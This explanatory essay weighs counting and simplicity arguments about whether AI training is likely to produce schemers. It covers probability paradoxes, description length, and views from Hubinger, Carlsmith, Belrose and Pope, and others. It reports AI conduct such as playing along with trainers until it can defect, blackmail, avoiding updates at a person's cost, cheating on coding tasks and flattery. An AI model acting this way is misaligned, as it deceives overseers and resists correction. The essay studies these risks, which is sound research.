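Goals raise the same difficulty. If we divide them into acceptable and unacceptable and know nothing else, the principle gives an acceptable goal a probability of 1/2. If we instead divide them into ten classes, such as goals about people, about money and about paperclips, and only one class is acceptable, the probability is 1/10.

We could also write each goal as a string of bits and call it acceptable if k particular bits have the right values. The acceptable share is then 2^(−k), however long the strings are. It is about one in a thousand if k is 10 and about one in 10^30 if k is 100. But k depends on the code we use to write the goals. If the first bit of the code recorded whether the goal is acceptable, k would be 1.

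A defender of the count could say that some of these divisions are contrived. Huemer gives the example of a stranger with a playing card in his pocket. The probability that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. We could get 1/6 by saying that the card is a three, a four or something else, and that a four is either a club or not, but nobody finds this convincing. Perhaps dividing goals into acceptable and unacceptable ones is equally contrived. This is a good reason to reject 1/2, but it doesn't help us choose between 1/10 and one in 10^30, because there is no fixed set of goals to count as there is with cards.

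We also can't rely on always using the finest division. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) consider being indifferent about the exact angles at which a die comes to rest. We would then expect it to stop at every tilt equally often, but dice almost never come to rest on a corner. Assigning a probability of 1/6 to each face works because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often.

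### Spaces with no equal weighting

Some sets allow no even spread of probability at all. If minds are programs, as Yampolskiy argues, they form an infinite list. Suppose every mind on it had the same probability p. If p were one in a million, the first two million minds would have a total probability of 2, which is impossible because the total for the whole list must be 1. Any other positive p would also push the total above 1 after enough minds. If p were 0, the total would be 0.

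We might instead work out the share of acceptable minds among the first million, then the first billion, and so on, but this share may never settle. In a row of marbles with one red, then two blue, four red, eight blue and so on, each group is twice as large as the one before. About a third of the marbles so far are red at the end of each blue group, and about two thirds are at the end of each red group, so the share swings between these values forever. Even when the share of acceptable minds does settle, listing the same minds in a different order can change the result.

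The impossibility proof relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an endless list of separate possibilities add up to the probability of the whole. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, notes that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti saw no real justification for this rule. Without it, each mind can have probability 0 while the whole set has probability 1. But strange results follow. Suppose two people each draw a mind in this way, and the first looks up her mind's position on the list. Whatever it is, only finitely many minds come earlier, so she should be certain that the other person's mind comes later. If the second person looks up her own mind's position, she should be just as certain that the first person's mind comes later, and they can't both be right.

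Continuous ranges cause less trouble as long as they have ends. We can spread probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, but not over all positive numbers, because infinitely many stretches of length 1 would each need the same share, and those shares couldn't add up to 1. The same problem affects arguments about the constants of physics.

Describing a goal may take infinitely many numbers, for example if the goal assigns a value to each of infinitely many outcomes. The space of such goals has infinitely many dimensions, and nothing in it works like ordinary volume. In three dimensions, a ball of radius 1 holds only a limited number of non-overlapping balls of radius 1/4. In infinitely many dimensions, we can put one small ball halfway out along each axis without any of them touching. Suppose the small balls all have the same volume. If that volume is more than zero, the big ball has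 infinite volume. If it is zero, everything has zero volume, at least in the usual spaces of this kind, where an infinite list of small balls covers the whole space. Either way, we can't say what fraction of the big ball a region fills.

We could still draw goals at random from such a space, for example by picking each value separately from an even spread between 0 and 1. The probability of drawing an acceptable goal would be 1/10 if one particular value had to fall within the right tenth of its range, and 0 if every value had to. But the spread would become uneven if we described the goals by the squares of these values, just as an even spread over the side lengths of cubes is uneven over the areas of their faces.

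Counting the settings of a real neural network, the alternative that Carlsmith mentions, avoids the problem of infinity, but the result still depends on what is treated as equally likely. One common format stores each weight in 16 bits and can represent numbers from −65,504 to 65,504. If every pattern of bits that stands for a number is equally likely, a weight has about a 48% chance of lying between −1 and 1. If every value in the range is equally likely, the chance is about one in 65,500. A network with billions of weights would behave very differently depending on which rule was used to draw them.

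### Letting the problem's symmetries decide

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that Bertrand's problem has a definite answer. He pictures someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand didn't say how large the circle was or where it lay, so the answer, if there is one, can't depend on either. This rules out two of the three methods. If the straws form chords with evenly spread endpoints on one circle, they won't on a smaller circle inside it. If the chords' midpoints are evenly spread in one circle, they won't be in a circle slightly to the left. Only an even spread of distances from the centre passes both tests, so the answer is 1/2.

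Jaynes and a colleague then stood over a five-inch circle and tossed broom straws at it. The lengths of 128 chords agreed very well with the prediction. Jaynes argues that anyone who produces a pattern other than the predicted one must produce different patterns on different circles, and a person who can barely hit the circle doesn't have the skill to do that. He admits that a precise enough machine could produce any pattern of chords.

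Jaynes's result depends on the straw staying where it is when the circle moves, which changes the midpoint of the chord. Drory (2015) argues in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that the same requirements about size and position lead to 1/3 or 1/4 when the chord is chosen in other ways. Shackel also objects that Jaynes treats each chord as part of a long line that could cross many circles, while Bertrand asked only about a chord of a circle.

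Van Fraassen tests this kind of repair on other examples. For quantities that can't be negative, we can require that the answer stay the same whatever units we use. The resulting rule gives the range from 1 to 10 the same probability as the range from 10 to 100. It works well for the cubes. If sides range from 1 to 3 cm, the chance of a side under 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or about 63%, whether we use lengths or areas. But the rule fails for a glass that holds 10 cc of water and wine, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least half the liquid is water is about 27% if we apply the rule to water's share of the liquid, but 50% if we apply it to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes didn't know how to solve this problem either. He suspected that it left so much unspecified that no answer could satisfy every symmetry.

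If we apply Jaynes's method to goals and know nothing about which outcomes an AI prefers, swapping the names of two outcomes shouldn't change our probabilities. With 1,000 possible outcomes, ten of which are good for people, the chance that the AI's favourite is a good one is 1%. But if we describe each good outcome in more detail and split it into 99, there are 990 good outcomes and 990 bad ones, and the chance is 50%. The method requires us to treat outcomes alike but doesn't define what counts as one outcome. It also assumes that the process that produces the AI is unaffected by which outcomes are which, but the AI's designers care a great deal about which ones are good. A company training an AI may aim badly, but it is trying to be more like the precise machine than like Jaynes with his broom straws.

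### Starting from what explains the rest

Huemer repairs the principle of indifference by applying it only to the most basic facts in the order of explanation. He imagines someone who draws a marble that is red, blue or green, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The marble's colour explains whether the lamp is on, so we should treat the three colours as equally likely. This gives the lamp a 1/3 chance of being on, rather than the 1/2 we would get by applying the principle directly to the lamp.

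Another of Huemer's examples is close to the question about AI. In it, scientists make an artificial brain and put it into one of four million possible physical states. The brain is in pain in 100,000 of those states, feels pleasure in 50,000 and feels neither in the rest. Someone who treats pain, pleasure and neither as equally likely gets a 1/3 chance of pain. Huemer says the physical state explains the feeling, so we should treat the physical states as equally likely instead, which gives 100,000 in 4,000,000, or 2.5%.

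This repair also lets us learn from experience. Suppose an unfamiliar process can produce only A or B each time, and it has produced A 98 times in a row. If we had started by giving every possible sequence of results the same probability, the chance of another A would still be 50%, because as many sequences continue with B as with A. Huemer says that the process's tendency to produce A explains the results, so we should spread our probability evenly over the possible tendencies. The chance of another A is then 99%. Counting every detailed possibility equally can thus stop us from learning from experience, which is a reason not to assume that every possible mind deserves the same weight.

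Huemer admits that his rule doesn't settle every case. Sometimes neither of two quantities explains the other, and sometimes we don't know what the most basic facts are. People who spread their probabilities over the properties of atoms had to start again when physicists discovered smaller particles.

His rule makes it hard to justify counting an AI's possible goals. A trained network's goals depend on its weights, so by analogy with the brain we should count settings of the weights. But training explains why the weights have their final values, so we should go back further, to the initial weights, the training data and the rewards. We know something about these, because programmers choose the rule that generates the initial weights and collect the data. Most of what we don't know is how these turn into goals, which we can't learn by more counting.

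### Belrose and Pope's objection

Belrose and Pope use these problems against the argument that training will probably produce schemers. They say the argument relies on the principle of indifference, which they say most philosophers reject. Without that principle, they argue, we can't infer that training tends to produce the more numerous kinds of network. They apply the same objection to Carlsmith's hazier version, because the "ways" in which an AI might become a schemer are even less well defined than the goals.

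Belrose and Pope consider whether Huemer's rule could save the argument, and reply that it would help only if an AI's goals were more basic than its behaviour and explained it. If an AI had a general engine for achieving goals and a separate slot that held the goal, as some people imagine, we might be entitled to spread our probability over the goals that could fill the slot. Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce such a slot, because staying ready for every possible goal would take a lot of resources when only a few goals are useful. They think an AI learns many habits that depend on the situation, and that people use the word "goal" to summarise the resulting behaviour.

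Belrose and Pope illustrate this with an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but perhaps it is aiming at little black dots, or at things that smell like flies. Natural selection couldn't have favoured one of these aims over another where they led to the same meals. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of evolution. Belrose and Pope side with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who thinks the frog has no precise aim for us to identify. If Rosenberg is right, the many goals we could list for the frog are different ways of describing it rather than different goals it might have.

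Belrose and Pope's objection is strong against anyone who derives a high probability of scheming directly from a list of goals, but weaker against the worry itself. An AI whose habits lead it to seize power is dangerous even if it has no precise goal, just as a frog that snaps at black dots will starve in a room full of dead flies and moving pellets, whatever we say it was aiming at. Belrose and Pope also put the probability that schemers arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but rejecting the principle of indifference can't justify that figure. If the number of possible schemers isn't evidence of how likely scheming is, it can't be evidence that schemers are rare. The low estimate has to come from their other claims, such as those about which solutions training favors.

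### The reply that almost any weighting will do

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader asked what counting adds once we admit that some possibilities are much more likely than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. Another reader replied that of course we need a measure, and understood the claim to be that most goals are misaligned on every measure that seems reasonable.

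In a 2026 online exchange that took this reply further, a critic used Bertrand's chords to argue that a count of goals depends on how we choose to describe minds. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on many maps because of how they flatten the globe, and the critic thought that a list of goals might distort the space of minds in a similar way. A defender of counting answered that almost none of the many ways to spread our uncertainty give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments. It counts weightings instead of minds, so it needs a way to weigh the weightings.

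The defender then offered the test case of a superintelligence that spends its time making anime catgirls. The defender would have bet 999,999 to 1 against this for an AI with a randomly drawn goal. To make that outcome likely, someone would have to build a lot of information about catgirls into the weighting. The defender thought the same was true of human happiness. The critic agreed that a catgirl-loving AI was very unlikely, but based this on what we know about companies and markets, which would select against it.

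The critic's best example was about animals. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most might produce shapeless lumps of brain. Someone who knew only this would expect a clever animal to be legless. Yet apes, dogs, elephants and crows all have legs, because legs help animals that live on land and have evolved repeatedly. The critic argued that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us, as evolution reliably produces legs.

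The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The defender suggested, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a random network has an astronomically small chance of being friendly, that learning from human data raises the chance to around 20%, and that further training raises it to perhaps 50%. The defender said that almost all the effort goes into understanding what training does. The critic accepted that counting possible minds provides some evidence, but said this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how people actually build AIs.

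They also disagreed about whether to assign a probability at all when we are this ignorant. The defender imagined a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares us and costs one cent if it doesn't. Anyone who would take the bet seems to have a probability in mind, but taking it commits them only to thinking that our chance of survival is above one in 100 billion, which is compatible with nearly every opinion. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that people who assess these risks use other tools for handling uncertainty as well as probabilities.

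### Whether agreement can replace a correct weighting

Agreement between weightings can be useful. If acceptable goals have a share of at most 1% under each of five weightings, they have at most 1% under any mixture of the five, so we don't have to know which weighting is correct or how likely each is to be correct.

This works for a definite set of weightings, but not for "almost all weightings", which requires a measure on the set of weightings. Shackel considers solving Bertrand's problem by being indifferent between all the ways of measuring chords and averaging their answers. He finds that there are many ways to be indifferent, and that they give different averages. For example, if one weighting gives acceptable goals 1/2, another gives them 1/10 and a third gives them about 1/1,000, the average is 20%. If we replace the third with 98 weightings based on slightly different codes, each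 giving about 1/1,000, the average falls to 0.7%, although we have learned nothing new about AI.

The defender of counting therefore has to say which weightings are reasonable and show that acceptable goals have a small share under all of them. This may be possible for weightings that contain no information about people. But weightings can agree because they all leave out the same thing. Bertrand's three methods all give a probability of at most 1/2 that the chord is longer than the triangle's side, but none of them describes a person who carefully aims each straw at the centre of the circle and gets a long chord nearly every time. Similarly, weightings that ignore training can all agree and still be wrong about AIs that people have trained.

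If acceptable goals have a small share under every weighting that ignores people, then an AI is unlikely to have an acceptable goal unless something in its history favours it. Bernoulli drew the same kind of conclusion about the planets, and it doesn't require a single correct weighting. To learn whether training favours acceptable goals enough, we also need to know how small their share is, and the weightings disagree about that. If the share is one in ten, a little over three bits of well-aimed selection would be enough to leave only acceptable goals. If it is one in 10^30, it would take about 100 bits. Both shares fit the claim that most possible goals are bad, but the second requires about thirty times as much selection.

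## Whether simpler goals deserve more weight

The main alternative to weighting all goals equally is to give simpler goals more weight, as Arbital's random draw does. This weighting also works for an infinite list of goals, which cannot be weighted equally.

### Weights from description length

A goal's description length, K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it in a given language. A short program can produce a million zeros by repeating one instruction, but the shortest program that produces the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of results.

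Each goal then gets a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program in bits. This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. A goal whose shortest program is three bits long gets a weight of 1/8.

If every string of bits were a program for a different goal, the weights would add up to infinity. The two one-bit strings would weigh 1/2 each, the four two-bit strings would weigh 1/4 each, and so on, so every length would add 1 to the total. A rule that no program may be the beginning of another keeps the total finite. Phone systems need the same rule. If 999 reaches the emergency services, no other number can start with 999, because the call would go through before the caller had finished dialling.

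Under this rule, the weights obey Kraft's inequality,

Σ 2^(−K(g)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all goals g. To see why, imagine tossing a coin forever. The tosses can begin with at most one program, because if they began with two, the shorter would be the beginning of the longer. The programs are therefore mutually exclusive outcomes, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Infinitely many programs can still fit. The programs 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to exactly 1. If the total for some language is below 1, dividing every weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

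Suppose one goal takes 20 bits to describe and another takes 120. The ratio of their weights is 2^(−20)/2^(−120) = 2^100, so the shorter goal gets about 10^30 times as much weight. But 2^100 goals of 120 bits each would together have as much weight as the 20-bit goal. A class of goals can therefore have a large total weight because it contains one short goal or because it contains an enormous number of long ones.

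Any weighting of an infinite list of programs must eventually favour shorter ones. There are only finitely many programs of each length, so the weights must shrink towards zero as programs get longer if the total is to be 1. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, notes that this preference for simplicity is weaker than it sounds. A weighting could give every 1,000-bit goal more weight than any 20-bit goal, as long as the weights eventually shrank for longer goals.

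### How much the language matters

The choice of language affects K, but only up to a point. By the invariance theorem, for any two general-purpose programming languages A and B there is a constant c such that

|K_A(g) − K_B(g)| ≤ c for every goal g.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in another. If we put an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of a program in B, we get a program in A. The shortest description in A is therefore longer than the shortest in B by at most the length of the interpreter. The same is true with A and B swapped, so c is the length of the longer interpreter.

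The constant is the same for all goals, but it can be large enough to reverse a comparison. If c is 200 bits, the theorem allows these lengths:

| Goal | Bits in language A | Bits in language B |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 20 | 120 |
| What people value | 120 | 20 |

Changing each length by only 100 bits reverses which goal gets more weight. In language A, paperclips get 2^100 times as much weight as human values, and in language B the ratio is reversed. Language B might have a built-in word for what people value but no words for wire or paper. A 200-bit interpreter would also be very short, since 200 bits is only 25 characters of ordinary text.

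With this constant, switching languages could add 200 bits to one goal and remove 200 from the other, so it can't reverse a gap of more than 400 bits. If paperclips took 1,000 bits and human values took a million, both languages would give paperclips more weight. But the constant has no upper limit across all languages. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for any complicated object they like. They describe the question of which languages are reasonable as a long-standing open problem. Carlsmith suspects that people who ignore this problem are assuming that simplicity is an objective property that every language measures imperfectly.

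Scientists can often ignore the constant because evidence outweighs it. If the choice of language puts a theory 200 bits behind a rival, 200 observations that each double its odds against that rival will make up the difference. But when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, further training doesn't change the odds between them, so the effect of the language remains.

### Human values as a long description

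Pessimists argue that if human values are complex, they have a long description and so get very little weight under this weighting. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger says that an AI with exactly its designers' values needs a whole part of its code to specify what they want, while a schemer only needs enough code to specify a simple goal, such as gold coins. If the designers' values take 1,000 more bits to specify than gold coins, they get about 10^301 times less weight.

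However, nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify human values. Finding a short program for something proves that its description length is small, but a long list of human goods doesn't prove that no shorter description exists. The digits of π look patternless, yet a short program can print as many of them as we like. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, because no program can compute its length, K, for every object.

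### Pointing at what people want

Hubinger's comparison also seems to assume that an AI has to specify human values from scratch, when it may already know a great deal about them. We can make this objection precise with conditional description length, K(g | w), which is the length of the shortest program that specifies g given w as an input. Specifying the text of *Hamlet* takes hundreds of thousands of bits, but if w is a library of a million books that includes it, about 20 bits are enough to identify it.

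For an AI, w is its world model, the part that represents how things work. A very capable AI needs a good world model whatever its goal is. If two AIs have the same world model, the bits needed to describe it cancel out when we compare them, so we should compare K(g | w) instead of K(g). If the model contains 2^27 concepts, or about 134 million, then 27 bits are enough to point at any of them, including a complicated one such as "what these people want". The AI's goal can therefore have a short description given its world model, even if it would take many more bits to describe without one.

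Hubinger describes how training could produce such a pointer. An AI that collects gold coins might start with a crude coin detector that misclassifies some other objects as coins. As the AI learns about the world, its world model comes to represent coins more accurately than the detector does. Training can then improve the AI's performance by connecting its actions to the world model and dropping the detector.

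But pointers to the wrong things are just as short. Hubinger's examples include whatever this computer has stored, whatever the person in that chair says, and whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. An AI may later learn that its designers meant something else, but this doesn't change what the pointer refers to. Hubinger's duckling would keep following a person even after learning that its mother is elsewhere.

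If all 134 million pointers are 27 bits long, weighting by simplicity gives them equal weight, which is the same as counting them. An acceptable goal that needs one particular pointer starts with a share of one in 134 million. This is still much better for the optimist, because training now has to supply 27 bits of well-aimed selection instead of 1,000. It can remove every pointer that leads to worse behaviour in training, but "what these people want" and "what these people will reward" may both remain if they differ only in situations that training doesn't cover.

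### Whether learners converge on human concepts

A pointer is short only if the world model has something convenient to point at. In *Alignment By Default*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a model that simulates every molecule in a forest. The model contains all the information about the trees but doesn't mark which molecules make up a tree, so referring to trees would still require describing how to find them. Similarly, a perfect molecular simulation of some people would contain their values without making those values easy to pick out. The conditional description length K(trees | w) can therefore be large even when the world model w contains complete information about the forest.

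Neural networks seem to do better. Researchers have found networks in which the concept of a tree corresponds to a single artificial neuron or a simple combination of a few. This happens with various network designs and training datasets, even though nobody programmed the networks to represent concepts this way.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever information about a thing is relevant far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in a tree makes no predictable difference to someone across the valley, because the random motion of the air in between drowns out its effects. A network can't track every molecule, so it does well to keep only the summary. Different learners should therefore arrive at many of the same concepts. Trees, like human values, are messy products of evolution, so a messy origin doesn't stop something from being a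 natural abstraction.

Wentworth put the probability at about 70% that a broad class of systems trained to make predictions would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later said that his claim was about the things people care about, and that he was less sure about human values themselves. The difference matters if an AI's goal is specified by pointing to one of its concepts, because an AI could have simple concepts of friendship, health and music without having any single concept of how much people care about each.

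Even if an AI had a simple representation of human values, Wentworth thought there was only a 10–20% chance that further training would lead it to pursue them. This gives 7–14% for both steps together, and he put the total at about 10%. The problem is that an AI could get a better fit to data about what people want by modelling how the data was collected. If people rated answers, for example, it could model the raters, including their mistakes. Wentworth hopes the data will be good enough to lead the AI to human values but too noisy for it to learn the details of the rating process. He admits there may be no such data.

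### Whether schemers have simpler goals

A schemer also has to understand what its trainers want, or it couldn't play along. The simplicity argument for scheming is that the schemer's own goals can be simpler than that. Carlsmith thinks people often confuse this with the counting argument, which says that "some schemer or other" is an easy target because there are so many schemers. It takes less evidence to show that a murderer is a man than to show that he is a man with brown hair and a dog, but this doesn't make any particular man simpler than another.

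The claim about individual schemers has some merit. Nearly any long-term goal can lead to scheming, so training could produce a schemer with the simplest such goal, while an honest AI needs a fairly specific goal. The size of this simplicity advantage depends on what the trainers reward. Hubinger is less worried about AIs that only learn to predict text, mainly because prediction is such a simple goal.

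Carlsmith tries to estimate how large the advantage could be. He prefers to measure simplicity by how many of a network's parameters a goal uses, since training has a limited number of them available. If a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most about a millionth of the network's parameters.

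Even this overstates the saving, because the schemer needs a concept of honesty anyway to fool its trainers. The comparison should therefore count only the extra parameters needed to turn a known concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn about, but he sees no obvious reason why someone who understands both would need a more complicated brain to pursue it than to pursue pleasure. If an AI had 2^50 concepts, a pointer to one of them would need at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, an honest AI with an average pointer would need at most 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

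Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how much each bit changes the odds of training producing a goal. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters for other work, 50 bits out of a trillion hardly matter. But if training chose goals with probability proportional to 2^(−K), a 50-bit advantage would favour the schemer by about a million billion to one (2^50). Hubinger seems to have something like this second view in mind, but Carlsmith doesn't take it for granted.

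The second picture also has an odd implication. If training favoured simplicity that strongly and could reach any design, an AI trained to collect gold coins might end up with whatever long-term goal is simplest, even if it had nothing to do with the training. Carlsmith gives the example of maximising hydrogen, but doubts this would happen. Someone could reply that concepts become simpler to pursue when training keeps using them, so pursuing coins would be simpler than pursuing hydrogen. But then the goal the trainers intended should become simpler too, since the training centres on it.

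A schemer must also work out when to play along and when to stop. Hubinger argues that this reasoning happens while the AI is running, so it takes time but doesn't make the code longer. Carlsmith thinks the reasoning might need parameters of its own. If the schemer's goal needs only 50 fewer parameters, even a little extra machinery could cancel that advantage. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but the difference may be very small.

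### Why simplicity can't separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can't learn what people who make mistakes want by watching them and looking for the simplest explanation of their behaviour. They describe a person using a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any irrational behaviour. R and p together explain the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π.

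Suppose Beth plays chess with her nephew and usually loses. All five of these pairs predict every move she makes:

| What Beth wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | She tries to get what she wants, but makes mistakes |
| To lose | She tries to get the opposite of what she wants, but makes the same mistakes |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever she wants |
| To make exactly these moves | She always does what she most wants at that moment |
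| To avoid exactly these moves | She always does what she least wants at that moment |

Watching more games won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring simpler explanations won't help either. Any pair that explains Beth's moves must contain enough information to work them out, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the moves. The last three pairs consist of that description plus a few lines of code, which makes them about as short as an explanation can be. The pair in which she wants to lose is the sensible pair with a minus sign added to each part, so the two are about equally short.

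These results hold for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the last three, because it has to specify exactly how irrational people are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and may change their minds when someone asks the question differently. A sensible explanation has to settle all this, so it contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

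Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring people's wants from their behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Humans share many of these assumptions, which is why people watching a game don't usually think a player is trying to lose. An AI that learns from human writing may pick them up too, since people often write about what others want. But it could also represent people in other ways that predict their behaviour equally well, so accurate predictions don't show that it has identified what we would call their wants. This makes it harder to check what an AI's goal refers to when the goal is defined by pointing to "what these people want".

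### Why program length should predict what a network learns

Scientists have reason to prefer simple theories because patterns in the world often turn out to be simple. A learning method with the same preference will tend to make better predictions. Carlsmith points out that this reason doesn't apply to goals. Unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal that a simple guess could match. A network might still end up with simple goals as a side effect, if the bias toward simplicity that helps it form accurate beliefs also shapes its goals.

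Program length is also a strange measure of difficulty for a neural network. A few lines of code can test whether a 300-digit number is prime by trying every smaller divisor, but the program would run for longer than the age of the universe. A network that performs a fixed number of steps can't carry out that procedure. Nobody knows a short program that recognises cats, but networks easily learn to recognise them.

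The Levin bound seems to connect a function's simplicity to how likely a neural network with random weights is to compute it. The probability that the network computes a particular function f is at most 2^(−K(f) + c), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f and c is a constant that doesn't depend on f. Complicated functions are therefore unlikely. But this is only an upper limit, so simple functions could be unlikely too, and c could be large, which would weaken the bound.

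Carlsmith, who hasn't studied the result in depth, suspects that it is close to trivial. Morse code gives E a single dot because E is common in English, not because E is simple. We could likewise give short codes to whichever functions random weights produce most often, and those functions would then count as simple. He finds it more interesting that experiments have linked high probability to a practical measure of simplicity, based on how well a function's outputs compress. But the experiment he cites used functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit, and comparing those is very different from comparing the goals of a schemer and an honest AI.

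## Which minds training can reach

Counting goals and measuring their descriptions both leave out how developers make an AI. Developers train nearly all of today's language models in the same general way, first to predict human text and then, using rewards, to do tasks well.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

In the first stage, pretraining, the network is trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). It assigns a probability to each possible word, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 2 bits if that probability was 1/4 and 1 bit if it was 1/2. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. Because people wrote the text, a network that predicts it well has to learn a lot about what people know and want. It also learns from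 many kinds of writers, so it can continue a sermon, a ransom note or a physics paper.

The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and a person, another AI or a set of automatic tests scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Unlike pretraining, which penalises the model for departing from what a person wrote, reinforcement learning rewards any method that scores well, including methods that no person would use.

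The first stage still limits what the second can do. One common method penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before reinforcement learning and r(y) is the reward for it, the ideal result of this method is a model that gives each answer with probability

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty for changing. Suppose a task is impossible to do honestly, the model would cheat once in 1,000 attempts, and cheating earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. If β is 0.2, the model ends up cheating about 13% of the time. If β is 0.1, it cheats 96% of the time. An answer that began with a probability of exactly zero never appears, however large its reward.

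Human text supplies the behaviours that rewards can strengthen, and the rewards affect which of them dominate. A long training run can still produce behaviour far from that of humans, because each round makes some rare behaviour common and the next round starts from there.

### The pressures on animals and on language models

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares these pressures with the ones that formed animals. He describes all animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud of points, in a large space. Language models differ from animals in their hardware and in how they learn, but he thinks the most important difference is what evolution and training select for.

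| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Main pressure | Surviving and reproducing in a dangerous physical world | Predicting human text, which supplies most of the training signal |
| Other pressures | Living in groups, with allies and enemies | Solving problems for reward, and keeping users coming back |
| Likely results | Fear, anger, self-preservation, bonding, curiosity, and drives for status and power | Imitating any kind of writer, guessing what the task is, and seeking approval |
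| Cost of failing at one task | Sometimes death | A lower score |

The last row is Karpathy's explanation of language models' uneven abilities. A model could solve hard problems and still miscount the letters in "strawberry", because nothing selected against models that couldn't count. Companies create the pressure to keep users by testing different versions on the public and favouring the ones people use most. Karpathy calls this "commercial evolution" and expects it to produce flattery.

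Karpathy describes pressures and guesses at the drives they produce. If the guesses are right, a language model has no inherited habit of fighting for dominance, which removes one reason to fear it. But it also has no history of depending on companions, which is one of the things that made people kind. Karpathy calls language models our first contact with a non-animal intelligence, though the contact is muddled because so much of what they learn comes from us.

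### Why some people expect reachable minds to be human-like

Optimists put more weight on what the models learn from people. If people and language models both learn by adjusting connections in a network, and the models learn from human writing, the trained models should fall in a small region of mind design space near human minds, and the size of the rest of that space would hardly matter.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that living things must keep feeding and repairing themselves or die, so evolution gave them ways to reject bad choices in advance, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. A language model writes text for people and takes its goals from their prompts, and Heylighen sees nothing in this that would give it a drive to survive or dominate. He also argues that models absorb human values along with human knowledge,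 and that these values help them focus on what is relevant. An intelligence without them would face the frame problem, in which there are far too many possible consequences to check. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

The point about relevance is weaker than the point about drives. A paperclip maker also needs a sense of what is relevant, but only of what is relevant to making paperclips. The argument about drives gives a reason not to expect ambition from a system that only answers prompts, but it doesn't rule out such a system doing harm in pursuit of a goal that somebody gave it.

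*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) defends the optimistic view against Yudkowsky and Soares. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They argue that training has much finer control over an AI than evolution had over us. Evolution could change only the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and nothing that a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like bringing up a child in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest. We can predict quite reliably that the child will come to agree.

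The comparison with a child supports a close link between training and behaviour, but a child starts with a human brain. The two sides disagree partly about whether the same lessons would produce the same motives in a very different learner.

### Whether the failures look human or alien

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six failures as evidence that AIs have "alien drives". They cite an early version of Claude Opus 4 that blackmailed people and tried to write self-spreading malware, and tests in which nine of ten models chose to let a person die, or acted out doing so, to avoid being updated. The other cases are a model that cheated on programming tasks, one that called itself "MechaHitler", one that became extremely flattering after an update, and models that fed users' delusions.

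Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They add that such behaviour is rare in AIs. They also argue that if we would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem willing to, we should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

Their larger complaint is that no observation seems to count against the alien theory. If an AI is nice, its critics say that many possible goals could make it act nice. Many goals could also lead a colleague to bring home-made cookies to the office, including a plan to poison everyone, but we don't take that one seriously without specific evidence.

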